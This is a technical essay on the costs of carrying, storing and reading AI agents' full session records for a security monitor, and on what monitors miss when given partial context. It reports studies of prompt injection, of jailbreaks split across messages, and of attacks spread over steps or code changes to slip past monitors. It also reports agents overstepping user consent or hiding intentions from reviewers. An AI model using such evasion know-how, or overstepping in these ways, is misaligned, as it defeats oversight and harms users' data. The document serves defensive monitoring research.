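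The saving applies to telemetry only if the recorder also stores just the new items. If it rebuilds the full history for each record, the archive still grows quadratically. The recorder also has to copy the server's responses as well as the agent's requests, because in the new mode the agent doesn't send the model's outputs back to the server, which already has them. Otherwise the recorder would miss the upload command that the model produced at call 180.

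The full history can still reappear occasionally. If the connection fails and the server has stored nothing on disk, the identifier stops working and the agent has to resend the whole conversation to continue it.

The same change affected some of OpenAI's own safety classifiers, which Yu and Nathan say now process only new input instead of rereading the full history every time. They don't say what those classifiers retain from earlier input. At call 180, a classifier that retained nothing would have no information about turn 3, just like a monitor that never received that turn.

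### What general-purpose compression can remove

Compression programs such as gzip replace a repeated stretch of text with a short reference to its earlier occurrence. This works well within a single record, but if a telemetry system compresses each record separately, a record cannot refer to text in an earlier one. If compression reduces every record to a quarter of its size, the 41.8 million tokens take up as much space as 10.5 million uncompressed tokens, but doubling the length of the session still roughly quadruples the volume.

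Putting all the records into one compressed stream may not help either, because gzip only matches repeats within the previous 32 KB. The previous copy of any item is at least one whole prompt back, and even the first prompt in the worked example is 40 KB, at about four bytes per token, so gzip misses every repeat. The last prompt is about 1.6 MB, so a compressor with a window of several megabytes would catch nearly all the repeats and shrink the data to nearly the size of the compressed distinct content.

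That kind of compression works only if the recorder keeps a session's records together and in order. To read call 180, the monitor would have to decompress the records that call 180 refers to. If one block went missing, later blocks might be unreadable, and a monitor behind a one-way link could not request the missing block again.

One advantage of compression over methods that only remove identical items is that it can also remove lines shared by different items. *TraceLite* found that 41.75% of tool outputs shared at least one line with another output from the same run, as can happen when an agent reads overlapping parts of a file. The figure counts outputs with any overlap, so much less than 41.75% of the text may be repeated.

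### Branches and sub-agents

Users sometimes fork a conversation, continuing it in two directions from the same point. Suppose a user forks the worked example after call 100 and runs each branch for another 100 calls. Both branches keep resending the shared history. The agent sends 72.7 million tokens in total, of which 610,000 are distinct, and the ratio of tokens sent to distinct tokens rises from 102 to about 119.

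Incremental transport avoids most of this repetition. In OpenAI's WebSocket mode, a new branch inherits the conversation if the server still holds the response it started from. If the server has discarded that response and no copy is on disk, the agent must send the full history once to start the branch.

A fork can leave out parts of the original conversation. Cerb's *Agent Transcripts*, the documentation for a product that supports forks, explains that a copy made for another provider's model omits the original system prompt and tools, along with the earlier summaries if the original had been compacted. A monitor that received only the new branch might then have no record of what the user said in turn 3.

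An agent can also hand part of a task to a sub-agent, which works on it and reports back. Suppose that after call 100 the main agent starts eight sub-agents, and each makes 20 calls. If each sub-agent receives a copy of the 210,000-token history, they send about 36.6 million tokens in total. If each instead receives only its own 10,000-token fixed prompt and a 2,000-token task description, they send about 5 million.

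*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a system in which each sub-agent receives its own instructions and a concise task, and answers in a single call. The coordinating agent works from a summary, which gains one fixed-length entry per step, instead of replaying its full history. If the agent resends the summary at every step, the total text sent still grows with the square of the number of steps, though it is much smaller than with the full history.

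Short descriptions save volume by leaving out context that the monitor may need. If the main agent gave a sub-agent the customer file, an address and an instruction to upload the file there, the sub-agent's record could be identical whether the upload was authorised or resulted from an injected instruction. To tell the two cases apart, the monitor would need the main agent's record and a link between the two records. Redpanda's system places a sub-agent's work inside the record of the agent that started it. In conversations recorded before Redpanda kept that link, the delegation appears as an ordinary tool call.

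### Rebuilding a lost record

Resending the history is wasteful, but it protects the monitor against lost records. Unless the history has been compacted, the prompt at call 180 contains both turn 3 and the web page, so the monitor could lose the records of all 179 earlier calls and still judge the upload. The upload command is in 21 records, because it appears in the model's response at call 180 and in the prompts of calls 181 to 200.

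If a link lost 1% of records at random, the chance of losing three particular records would be one in a million. Items near the end of a session are less protected because fewer later prompts repeat them, and an action in the final call appears in only one record. Real losses also tend to cluster. An outage lasting from the web page's arrival until the next compaction could remove every copy of the page.

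Redpanda's system could use this redundancy to rebuild missing turns from the message history in other model calls, according to the June version of *See What Your Agent Did* (2026). Turns could go missing because the original records had passed their retention period or been lost on the way to storage. The rebuilt turns kept the order of the speakers and the general content, but lacked token counts, timings and the arguments of tool calls. For the customer-file upload, the missing arguments would include the address. OpenTelemetry's format for message histories has room for tool arguments, so their absence was a limit of Redpanda's method. A later version of the documentation no longer mentions rebuilding.

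Repeated copies can expose a later change to a message, though they don't show that the message is genuine, because they all come from the agent's side. If somebody rewrote turn 3 on the host after call 100, the monitor's records of the first 100 calls would still contain the original wording. A system that sends each item only once lacks this protection, and if the record containing turn 3 is lost, no later record will replace it.

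## The cost of carrying, keeping and reading everything

It costs money to send full records, store them and have the monitor read them, usually with a language model whose provider charges by the token. These three costs differ enormously in size, so reducing one may hardly change the total.

### Carrying a day's sessions

Anthropic's price list, *Pricing*, lists an average 10 kB web page as about 2,500 tokens, or four bytes per token. At that rate, the 200-call session in the worked example takes 167 MB if the recorder copies every prompt as the agent sent it, and 1.6 MB if it keeps one copy of each item.

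A company running 10,000 such sessions a day would have to carry about 1.7 TB a day (155 Mbit/s averaged over 24 hours) if it carried the resent prompts, or 16 GB (1.5 Mbit/s) if it carried only the distinct content.

One-way hardware can carry either the resent prompts or just the distinct content, though the cheapest versions may be too slow for the resent prompts. OPSWAT sells a one-way gateway in 100 Mbit/s, 1 Gbit/s and 10 Gbit/s versions. The slowest could not keep up with the resent prompts but has more than 60 times the capacity that the distinct content needs. Arbit (2025) makes a 10 Gbit/s receiving module with no transmitter. Owl Cyber Defense's *Owl Talon Torrent 1U Data Diode* (2025) describes a rack-mounted appliance that also reaches 10 Gbit/s, and the company rates the pair of network cards inside it at up to 100 Gbit/s.

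The rating can depend on the protocol. genua's *vs-diode Hardware* lists 8,230 Mbit/s for TCP, the protocol behind most internet connections, but 3,431 Mbit/s for a single TCP connection. For UDP, a simpler protocol that sends packets without waiting for replies, it lists 640 Mbit/s, about four times the average rate of the resent prompts.

### How large real sessions are

A 200-call session is longer than most. In the *TraceLab* data, the median session had 25 tool calls and the mean was 101, because a few sessions were very long. One in a hundred had more than about 1,400.

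The dataset's 4,265 sessions averaged 12.9 million input tokens each, or about 51 MB. According to *TraceLab*, cache misses inflate the count of new tokens 3.8 times, so only about 0.6 billion of the 2.34 billion tokens counted as new were really new. The dataset's figures for how much the prompt grew at each call give nearly the same total. An average session therefore had about 144,000 distinct tokens, or 0.6 MB, and the agent sent each one about 90 times on average. The worked example is roughly three times as large, with a similar ratio of input tokens to distinct tokens.

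*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collects the logs of 635,886 sessions that coding agents ran on GitHub's servers between May 2025 and September 2026, across more than 40,000 software projects. The logs contain prompts, the agents' reasoning, and every tool call with its arguments and result. Sessions with a non-empty log averaged 45.6 tool calls. The logs take up 63.0 GB, or about 99 KB per session. They are stored in Parquet, a format that usually compresses its contents, so the uncompressed text is probably several times larger, though the logs would still fit on a memory card.

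Autonomous agents may add larger items. *TokTier* analyses a public set of autonomous coding sessions in which the median call added about 3,800 characters. At that rate, 200 calls would add 760 KB. The worked example assumes about twice as much per call. Multiplying the median by the number of calls understates the total, because the occasional very large tool output hardly affects the median.

Images could make sessions far larger. Suppose an agent that operates a web browser receives a 500 KB screenshot at each of its 200 calls. The screenshots add 100 MB of distinct content, about 60 times as much as the text. With ten thousand such sessions a day, sending each screenshot once would require 93 Mbit/s. If the agent resent all its earlier screenshots with every call, the sessions would require 9.2 Gbit/s, nearly the full capacity of a 10 Gbit/s device.

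Files are a separate problem because an agent can upload one without opening it. The customer file's contents might then never appear in the conversation, so a monitor with every prompt still couldn't check whether the file held real customer data. If the file were 1 GB, sending the monitor a copy would mean sending as much data as the distinct text of about 600 sessions.

### Peaks on a link without acknowledgements

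An operator has to size a link for its peak load, not just its average. If all 10,000 sessions take place in an eight-hour working day, the resent prompts need 464 Mbit/s during those hours and the distinct content needs 4.6 Mbit/s. Traffic also bunches within the day. If 1,000 agents make their last call at the same moment, their prompts total 1.6 GB and take 13 seconds to send over a 1 Gbit/s link. The new items in those prompts total 8 MB and take less than a tenth of a second.

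On a two-way TCP connection, the receiver keeps reporting how much more data it has room for, and the sender pauses when the room runs out. Over a one-way link, the sender gets no such reports. Packets wait in a buffer in the receiving computer's memory until a program collects them. When the buffer is full, the computer discards new packets, and the sender keeps transmitting.

In *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, Story and den Besten (2026) measured packet loss on a 1 Gbit/s diode they built from about $70 worth of fibre-optic parts. They sent a billion random bits through it 10,000 times under each of many settings. On Linux, 99.99% of the lost packets were lost because the receiving program was too slow to collect them, and almost none because of a fault in the link. Linux's default buffer holds 213 kB, which a full-speed 1 Gbit/s stream fills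 in less than two milliseconds.

Slowing the sender down did not always help. When the receiving program used the same thread to collect packets and write them out, only 33% of transfers succeeded at 500 Mbit/s, compared with 99.6% at full speed. With a separate thread for writing and the largest possible packets, all 10,000 transfers at 500 Mbit/s succeeded. On a Mac receiving small packets at 1 Gbit/s, increasing the buffer from 213 kB to 8.4 MB raised the success rate from 0% to 100%.

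The three transfer programs that Story and den Besten got to work reliably on Linux delivered about 250 to 620 Mbit/s of useful data. Part of the remaining capacity carried extra data that let the receiver repair losses. An operator should therefore plan around a rate the receiver has sustained in tests, which may be well below the datasheet figure.

The sender can smooth out peaks by queueing records and releasing them at a fixed rate, because it can measure its own queue even though it can't observe the receiver's. But this delays the records. Suppose the resent prompts arrive at 464 Mbit/s all day and the link delivers 425 Mbit/s, the rate one of the tested programs achieved. After eight hours, 140 GB is waiting, and a record produced at the end of the day reaches the monitor 44 minutes late, far too late to protect the customer file. Sending only the distinct content would use about 1%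 of the same link.

The receiver also needs spare memory to hold incoming data during its own interruptions. If its disks stop accepting data for one minute, it must hold about 3.2 GB of resent prompts at the full rate of that link, or 34 MB of distinct content at the working-day rate.

GCSB recommends monitoring the volume of data that crosses a diode, since a sudden change may indicate malicious activity. This check works better when the sender transmits each item only once. Resending everything each time exaggerates the effect of a long session on volume, so an unusual volume may only mean that someone worked longer than usual.

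### Keeping the records

Over six months, the fleet of 10,000 sessions a day would accumulate 306 TB of resent prompts or 3.0 TB of distinct content. If plain cloud storage costs $0.02 per GB a month, a full six-month archive would cost the operator about $6,100 a month for the resent prompts or $60 for the distinct content.

Storage that a model can search costs far more than plain disks. OpenAI charges $0.10 per GB per day for files its models can search, according to its price list, *Flagship models*. At that rate, six months of resent prompts would cost about $28,500 a day to store, and six months of distinct content about $280 a day. Keeping one copy of each item in searchable storage costs only slightly more than keeping all the copies on plain disks.

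European law may require an operator to keep some of these records. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, so that people can spot risks and check how the system is working. Under Articles 19 and 26, companies that provide or deploy these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law moved their start date to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

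An ordinary coding agent is unlikely to count as high-risk. Even for systems that do, the Act requires logs of relevant events, which may not include the full text of every message and tool output. An operator could therefore comply and still lack the user's message from turn 3.

By contrast, the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose and requires the holder to delete it once it is no longer needed for that purpose. A monitor's operator can argue that detecting theft is such a purpose, but that argument gets weaker the longer the operator keeps routine sessions that nobody has questioned.

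### The privacy cost of a complete archive

A complete archive collects text from many machines in one place, including passwords that tools have printed, customers' details, unreleased source code and things employees typed without expecting anyone else to read them. An intruder who gets into the archive doesn't need to break into the individual machines to get this text.

Anyone with read access can easily copy data in bulk. GitHub displays agents' logs for public projects, so Richards and colleagues could collect 75.6 million log entries without asking any developer to opt in. They removed names, email addresses and profile texts from the user records, but the prompts and tool results remained in the logs. A company's private archive would be harder to reach but more sensitive.

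Removing the text from a record protects people's privacy but can make the record useless to a monitor. The *TraceLab* team deleted users' messages and the text of tool inputs and outputs before releasing their data, but kept the character counts. A monitor reading such a record could tell that the user wrote 300 characters in turn 3, but not whether they authorised an upload.

A less drastic measure is OpenTelemetry's option of storing the content separately from the telemetry. The standard recommends this for production systems because operators can then give different people access to each. Engineers investigating slow requests could see timings and token counts without seeing customer data. An operator could also delete the content after, say, 30 days and keep the event log for six months. The operator would then hold about 490 GB of distinct content at any time, but nobody could reread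 a session from two months earlier to investigate a theft discovered today.

Even behind a one-way link, a monitor that uses a model hosted by an outside company needs a connection to that company, and it sends every session it reads over that connection. The operator can avoid this by running a model on its own machines. With a hosted model, it can at least limit where the processing happens. Anthropic charges 10% more per token to keep processing in the United States, and OpenAI charges 10% more for regional processing with its newer models.

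### Reading the records

A monitor would read 410,000 tokens if it read the finished session once, and about 41.8 million if it reread the history after every call. Only rereading lets it consider the upload at call 180 in full context before the session ends.

Anthropic charges $2 per million input tokens for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-priced model. Storing text in the provider's cache for five minutes costs $2.50 per million tokens, and reading it back costs $0.10. OpenAI charges the same three rates for GPT-6.2 Sol, but its cache keeps the text for 30 minutes. The table shows input costs at these prices. The third row uses Anthropic's half-price rate for requests that can wait, and the fourth assumes the cache never misses.

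| How the monitor reads | Tokens per session | Cost per session | Cost of 10,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every call, no cache | 41.8 million | $83.60 | $836,000 |
| Once | 410,000 | $0.82 | $8,200 |
| Once, at the half-price rate | 410,000 | $0.41 | $4,100 |
| After every call, perfect cache | 41.8 million | $5.16 | $51,600 |

Caching reduces the cost of constant rereading by about 94%, to $5.16, but that is still more than six times the cost of a single reading. The repeated history accounts for $4.14 of this, even at one-twentieth of the normal price. A 200-token verdict from the monitor after each call would add $0.40 per session at Sonnet's output price.

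Cache misses late in a session are expensive. If the user takes a ten-minute break before call 200, Anthropic's five-minute cache expires, and loading the history again costs about $1.02 instead of the four cents it costs to reread it from the cache. Anthropic also offers a one-hour cache, but writing to it costs twice the normal input price.

A monitor that rereads everything with the agent's own model nearly doubles the cost of running the agent. In the *TraceLab* data, cached history accounted for 59.5% of the agents' costs, new input for 29.2% and output for 11.2%. Repeating all the input would therefore add about $8.60 to the average session, which cost $9.70. A few very long sessions raised that average, and the median session cost $0.61.

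Cheaper models reduce the bill but may limit how much the monitor can read at once. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 per million tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, and five times as much for longer ones. The worked session passes 100,000 tokens at call 47. An operator could split the finished session into five parts and have Haiku read them for $0.04 in total, but turn 3 would be in the first part and the upload in the last, so Haiku would not read them together.

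OpenAI also discounts background requests to GPT-6.2 Sol, by 30% if the answer can take up to two hours and by 40% if it can take up to eight. A monitor using these rates might detect the theft in time to trace the file, but too late to stop the upload.

### When reading dominates the total

Bolin notes that running the model costs an agent more than network traffic, and this usually holds for a monitor too. Story and den Besten report that some commercial diodes cost more than $100,000, and $100,000 spread over five years is about $55 a day. Plain storage for six months of distinct content adds $2 a day. Having Sonnet read each of the 10,000 daily sessions once costs $8,200 a day, more than 140 times the combined cost of the diode and storage. Even if Haiku reads the sessions in parts, reading costs $410 a day, about seven times that combined cost.

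Carrying and storing everything can cost more than reading it if the operator stores every resent prompt. Plain storage then costs about $204 a day, and the diode brings the total to $259, while Haiku at its half-price rate could read the distinct content for $205. Searchable storage for the resent prompts would cost $28,500 a day, which is more than even Sonnet's reading bill. Sessions full of screenshots would also raise the cost of carrying and storing the data, even if the monitor never looked at the images.

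These totals leave out staff, electricity and the work of protecting the archive. For small deployments, those could easily exceed all three bills, since a company with ten sessions a day would spend only $8.20 to have Sonnet read them.

### Receiving everything without reading it all

Unlike the sender, the monitor can wait until it sees a doubtful action before choosing what to read. Carrying and storing one copy of each item costs little, so an operator can send everything to the monitor's side and still spend little on reading.

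Suppose that after each call Haiku reads the user's messages and the agent's latest action, about 5,000 tokens. Over 200 calls, this costs $0.10. If Haiku flags 2% of sessions and Sonnet reads each of those once in full, the average cost per session rises by less than two cents. Monitoring the whole fleet then costs about $1,200 a day, compared with $8,200 if Sonnet reads every session once and $51,600 if it rereads the history after every call.

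OpenTelemetry's conventions allow for a similar separation. Operators often keep telemetry for only a sample of calls, to limit its volume, but the conventions recommend running the code that uploads conversation content for every call, sampled or not. The content is then available if somebody later has a reason to read it.

In the customer-file case, the monitor may not need to read the whole session. When the upload looks doubtful at call 180, ordinary software can search the stored session for the destination address without using any tokens. The search finds the user's message from turn 3 in the authorised history and the web page in the injected one. If the page is 10,000 tokens long, Sonnet can read it for about $0.02, compared with about $0.74 for the whole session up to that point.

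The search would miss an address that the web page spelled out in words or split into pieces, and the monitor would then have to read more of the session. But if the quick first reading raises no alarm, nothing prompts the monitor to search or read further, even though it has already stored the evidence.

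## What a monitor misses when it is sent less

A monitor that overlooks stored evidence can go back and read it. If the sender left the evidence out, the monitor must judge the action from what it received, and using a better model may not help. Any monitor's performance is limited by how much the records it receives differ between harmful and legitimate actions.

### A ceiling on balanced accuracy

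Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad cases a monitor flags and the share of good cases it passes. A monitor that flags everything, flags nothing, or decides by coin toss scores 50%.

Let P₀ be the probability distribution of the records that reach the monitor when an action is legitimate, and P₁ the distribution when it is harmful. The total variation distance between them, TV, is the largest gap in probability that any set of records A can show:

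TV = max over A of [P₀(A) − P₁(A)].

TV is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no record can occur in both. If the records name the outside contractor in 80% of authorised uploads and 30% of injected ones, and do not differ in any other way, TV is 0.5.

Xu uses TV to bound what a monitor can achieve:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV.

The proof takes a few lines. Let A be the set of records that the monitor passes. It passes a share P₀(A) of the good cases and flags a share 1 − P₁(A) of the bad ones, so its balanced accuracy is

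½ [P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)] = ½ + ½ [P₀(A) − P₁(A)].

By definition, the last bracket is at most TV. A monitor reaches this bound if it passes exactly the records that are more common among legitimate actions. Deciding partly at random doesn't help, because the monitor's score is then an average of the scores of fixed monitors, and none of those exceeds the bound.

In the contractor example, the ceiling is 75%. A monitor reaches it by passing uploads whose records mention the contractor and flagging the rest. It then passes 80% of the good cases and flags 70% of the bad ones.

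Shortening the records by a fixed rule, such as keeping only the last six calls, cannot raise TV. Any set of short records has the same probabilities as the set of full records that the rule would turn into them. A monitor with the full records could therefore make any decision that a monitor with the short ones can. TV is a maximum over sets of records, and for the short records it covers fewer sets, so it cannot be larger.

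In the customer-file case, calls 175 to 180 fit both histories equally well, so TV is 0 and no monitor can score above 50% from those calls alone. Sending 170 more calls would not raise that limit if they also looked the same in both histories. Sending the user's messages would raise it to 100%, because only one history contains the request.

The bound also limits detection at a given rate of false alarms. Rearranging it shows that the share of bad cases flagged can exceed the share of good cases flagged by at most TV. If staff tolerate alarms on 1% of legitimate uploads, a monitor with TV = 0 can catch at most 1% of the thefts, and one with TV = 0.5 can catch at most 51%.

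A fleet of agents would produce a mix of cases. If the last six calls included the deciding item in 40% of sessions and gave no clue in the rest, TV would be 0.4 and the ceiling 70%.

In practice, a monitor can score far below its ceiling. Shortening the record sometimes narrows the gap, because models often read long records badly. Xu therefore splits a monitor's shortfall from 100% into three parts: what the records cannot show, what that kind of monitor has no basis for looking for, and what it could have used but didn't.

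### Monitors without the fact they need

Xu measured these parts in a simpler setting, where an assistant serves several customers and might give one customer another's data. A customer asks for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and the assistant answers with one. The monitor must approve the reply or block it as a leak.

The test covers 40 kinds of detail, each with four equally plausible values. For every trial, software randomly draws two of the four and assigns one to the user and the other to somebody else, with equal odds either way. Each value is therefore as likely to appear in a leaked reply as in a clean one. The reply alone gives no information about whether it is a leak, so TV is exactly 0.

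The monitors were nine models, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives their average balanced accuracy. In the middle row, the monitor also receives a second run of the same request, with a different customer's data in the system. If the stated value changes between the runs, it must depend on somebody else's data. The comparison rule is an instruction to block the reply if the two values differ.

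| What the monitor receives | Without a comparison rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The reply alone | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| The reply and a second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The reply and the user's true value | 68.2% | 100% |

Monitors that were sent only the reply had nothing to compare it with, so under the rule they had to imagine the second run. The values they imagined matched the real ones 1.2% of the time, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. They mostly repeated the value they had just read.

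Six models were given the true value in the test. Without the rule, they scored between 49% and 89%, so at least one did no better than chance even though it had the answer. With the rule, all six scored 100% on 80 trials of each kind.

A monitor therefore needs the missing fact, but having it may not be enough. In another test, every leaked value was of the wrong type, such as a blood group in place of an address. TV was 1, and a 20-line program scored 100%, but the models averaged 60.9%. When Xu added a sentence telling seven of them to check whether the value was of the right type, their average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. The same sentence made no difference when TV was 0. Sun and colleagues found something similar in records of agents' work, where better retrieval of evidence sometimes came with a weaker understanding of the related decision.

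Longer transcripts did not help either, unless they contained the deciding fact. Xu embedded the replies in agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns, and without a second run the monitors stayed within one percentage point of 50% at every length. The pattern also held for replies from a real model-serving program with a known security flaw. The paper's main text and appendix describe slightly different versions of that test, but in both the monitors scored near 50% with one run and above 90% with two runs and the rule.

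An unintended clue inflated monitors' scores on an early version of the benchmark. Xu wrote the pairs of values by hand, and two leading models approved all 40 as impossible to tell apart. But in 25 of the 28 pairs that could be ranked, the other customer's value was the larger or later one. Monitors given the true value scored 90% on that version, partly by using this clue, and fell to 68.2% once the values were interchangeable. An experiment that withholds part of an agent's record could go wrong in the same way if the remaining items hint at the answer.

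*The Oversight Gap* is a single-author preprint that uses mostly synthetic cases and models well behind the current ones. It studies missing comparison data, not telemetry that somebody has cut short. Xu also notes that adding a single sentence changed the results considerably, so other wordings might change them again. A current model might well compare the two values without being told to. These limitations apply to the 68.2% figure but not to the 50% ceiling at TV = 0, which is a theorem.

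### Guessing instead of abstaining

When the record doesn't contain enough information to decide a case, a monitor should say so. Xu gave the monitors a third option, "cannot verify", on cases that were provably undecidable. They chose it 12.6% of the time on average, and the model that chose it most often did so 24% of the time.

Otherwise they guessed, and the guesses differed by model. Llama 3.1 8B approved 98% of the leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the clean replies. With the customer file, a monitor like Llama would let the theft through, and one like Claude would block a file that the contractor needs. Either way, staff couldn't tell from the verdict that the monitor had never received turn 3.

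Xu's monitors received no notice that anything was missing, and a marker in place of the missing item might make them abstain more often. But monitors also reach verdicts before the evidence has appeared. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) includes conversations that head towards misuse but end in a refusal at the point where the first real evidence would have appeared. Several types of monitor flagged between 15% and 57% of these conversations before that point, which was 1.5 to 5.7 times the false-alarm rate the test allowed.

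Making a monitor abstain more often helps only if it abstains on the right cases. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tests a simple program that withholds an agent's answer after repeated tool errors, or when the answer contains a number that no tool returned. The program took only a few millionths of a second per session, but its choices on these tasks were worse than chance. It withheld answers on 186 tasks, of which a control run without the program got 100 wrong. Withholding 186 answers at random would have caught about 130 wrong ones.

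### Earlier turns

A monitor that lacks context can raise a false alarm because it didn't see something that excused the action, or miss a bad case because it didn't see something that incriminated the agent. Earlier user messages can contain either kind of evidence.

*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) measures the effect on conversations in which some users try to talk a model out of its safety rules. The paper's detector scored each user message twice, once alone and once with all the user's earlier messages. A conversation counted as flagged if any of its messages triggered the detector.

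| What the detector read | Harmful conversations missed | Harmless conversations flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each message alone | 6.3% | 51.2% | 71.2% |
| Each message with the earlier ones | 4.2% | 22.0% | 86.9% |

The percentages are consistent with a test set of 142 harmful and 82 harmless conversations. If those counts are right, seeing the earlier messages prevented 24 false alarms but caught only three more harmful conversations. A plausible reason is that an odd-looking message often makes sense once the detector has seen the ones before it, and a detector that flags a conversation for any single message has many chances to be wrong. The simpler classifier in the same test flagged every conversation with or without the extra context.

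The authorised upload would be a false alarm of this sort. Claude Code's classifier also raised such false alarms when it received only tool calls, because it blocked requested actions, but that version missed the fewest dangerous actions of any that Anthropic tried.

With sub-agents, missing context can hide a bad action instead. The main agent's instruction appears in the sub-agent's record where a user's message would, so whatever the main agent delegates looks fully authorised. Anthropic therefore runs its classifier when the main agent delegates the task, while the record still shows that the agent, not the user, chose it. It runs the classifier again on the sub-agent's whole history when the results come back, in case something the sub-agent read has hijacked it.

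Attackers can also create the problem deliberately by splitting a harmful task into pieces that look innocent on their own. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* found, as Chen and colleagues had reported in 2025, that monitors that carry information from one request to the next do better against this tactic than monitors that start afresh each time.

An attack can be split into steps without becoming less effective. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), a weaker model broke each of 12 tasks into steps and passed them one by one to a stronger model, adapting each step to the previous answer. The pair solved 63.9% of the tasks, compared with 44.4% when the stronger model received each task whole. When the weaker model chose all the steps in advance, the pair solved 27.8%.

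Which information a monitor keeps seems to matter more than how much it keeps. Xu cites work by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland on attacks spread over several changes to a codebase. Monitors that received more of the history remained easy to evade. A monitor that tracked suspicious links between the changes did much better, and combining it with other monitors cut the escape rate for gradual attacks from 93% to 47%.

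Kim (2026), in *Defensive M2S*, trained guard models to read conversations compressed into a single short message. The best setup caught 93.8% of attacks while reading 173 tokens per conversation instead of 3,231. So a monitor can read about 95% less text and still catch most attacks, at least on that benchmark. The catch rate doesn't measure how many harmless conversations the model would flag, and false alarms were the main problem caused by missing history in the jailbreak tests above.

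### Replies read with their prompts

A model's reply can look harmless to a monitor that hasn't seen the prompt. Anthropic's earlier classifiers against weapons-related requests had this weakness because one classifier read the prompt and another read only the output. Attackers got past them by scattering a request through a longer text or by having the model answer in code words defined in the prompt.

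In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair of classifiers with a single one that reads each batch of output as the model writes it, together with the conversation so far. To compare the two systems, Anthropic had people look for attacks that worked across eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

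| | Output read alone | Output read with its prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Attack queries submitted | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities found | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | 0.0187 | 0.0089 |
| Ordinary requests refused | 0.073% | 0.038% |
| Relative computing cost | 100 | 150 |

Both kinds of error roughly halved. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports that reading both sides cut successful attempts by more than half. The counts are too small to support that claim on their own. If the two systems were equally hard to break, the 15 vulnerabilities would still split at least this favourably for the new one about a quarter of the time.

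The two systems also differed in more than context. The new classifier used a larger model to read outputs than the old one did, which explains the extra computation and may explain some of the improvement. They also guarded different versions of Claude, though Cunningham and colleagues expected this to matter little.

A later version, which also reads outputs with their prompts, gives the result some support. Attackers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as before, but Anthropic had since changed the questions and the rewards, so the figures are not strictly comparable. In this version, a small classifier read every exchange and passed about a tenth of them to a larger one, and together they used 28% of the compute the original pair had needed.

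These classifiers need access to the conversation while the model is replying, which is easy for Anthropic because it runs the model. An outside monitor that received only the replies would have the same limitation as the old output classifier.

### Tool outputs

Claude Code's classifier is designed to work without tool outputs. The complete system missed 17% of the 52 real cases of an agent going too far and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff.

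These figures don't show how many of the misses tool outputs would have prevented, though most of the real misses that Anthropic examined came from misjudging the user's consent. The version with tool outputs performed worse, but it also received the agent's prose, so the drop could have come from either addition or from the longer text. Anthropic published no numbers for this drop.

When the classifier's second stage reasoned over the same records as the quick first stage, it mostly exchanged one kind of error for another. The first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the real overeager ones. The second stage cut false alarms to 0.4%, which makes the product far less annoying to use, but it missed 17% of the overeager actions. Balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 92.5% to 91.3%. On synthetic cases of data theft, it rose slightly, from 94.9% to 97.0%.

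The classifier doesn't see tool outputs, but a separate program scans web pages, files and command results for planted instructions before the agent reads them, and adds a warning if it finds any. Anthropic later paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test the whole system with 72 prompt-injection scenarios, each run ten times. No attack succeeded against any of three Claude models. But on average only 0.09% of attacks had succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without these protections, so the test could show little about what the classifier adds.

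A different exercise suggests that some facts about the agent's surroundings do help. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and told Anthropic which ones got through. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, including whether a code repository is public or private and whether it holds unsaved changes. On attacks that Anthropic had never received, the updated classifier caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

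Anthropic also added rules about handling data, so context may not explain the whole improvement. The classifier may also miss fewer attacks just because it blocks more, which the miss rate alone can't rule out. The choice of context still makes sense, because whether a repository is public is a short fact that software can look up and a hostile web page can't easily change. Uploading the same code may be routine if the repository is private but a leak if it is public, so without this fact TV could be close to 0 for such cases.

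OpenAI made a different choice for Codex, where a second agent reviews actions that would go beyond the first agent's restricted area. According to OpenAI's documentation, the reviewer receives a compact transcript with the user's messages, the relevant tool calls and their outputs. The reviewer can also look up missing context without changing anything, but it rarely does.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that this reviewer missed 9.7% of synthetic cases in which the agent went too far and 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections. It rejected 0.9% of real requests that went to review. The 9.7% and Anthropic's 17% aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic used 52 real cases, OpenAI used synthetic ones, and the models differed.

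The Codex reviewer has a different gap, because it never receives actions that stay inside the restricted area. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside. Trębacz and colleagues warn that an agent hiding its intentions might act there unobserved, or write a harmless-looking request when it asks to act outside the area.

Some checks are impossible without tool outputs. The simple program in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* compares the numbers in an answer with the numbers that tools returned. If the agent invents a figure without calling any tool, the program has nothing to compare it with. A monitor that doesn't receive tool outputs can't check any figure this way, whether true or invented.

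### The agent's reasoning and the surrounding files

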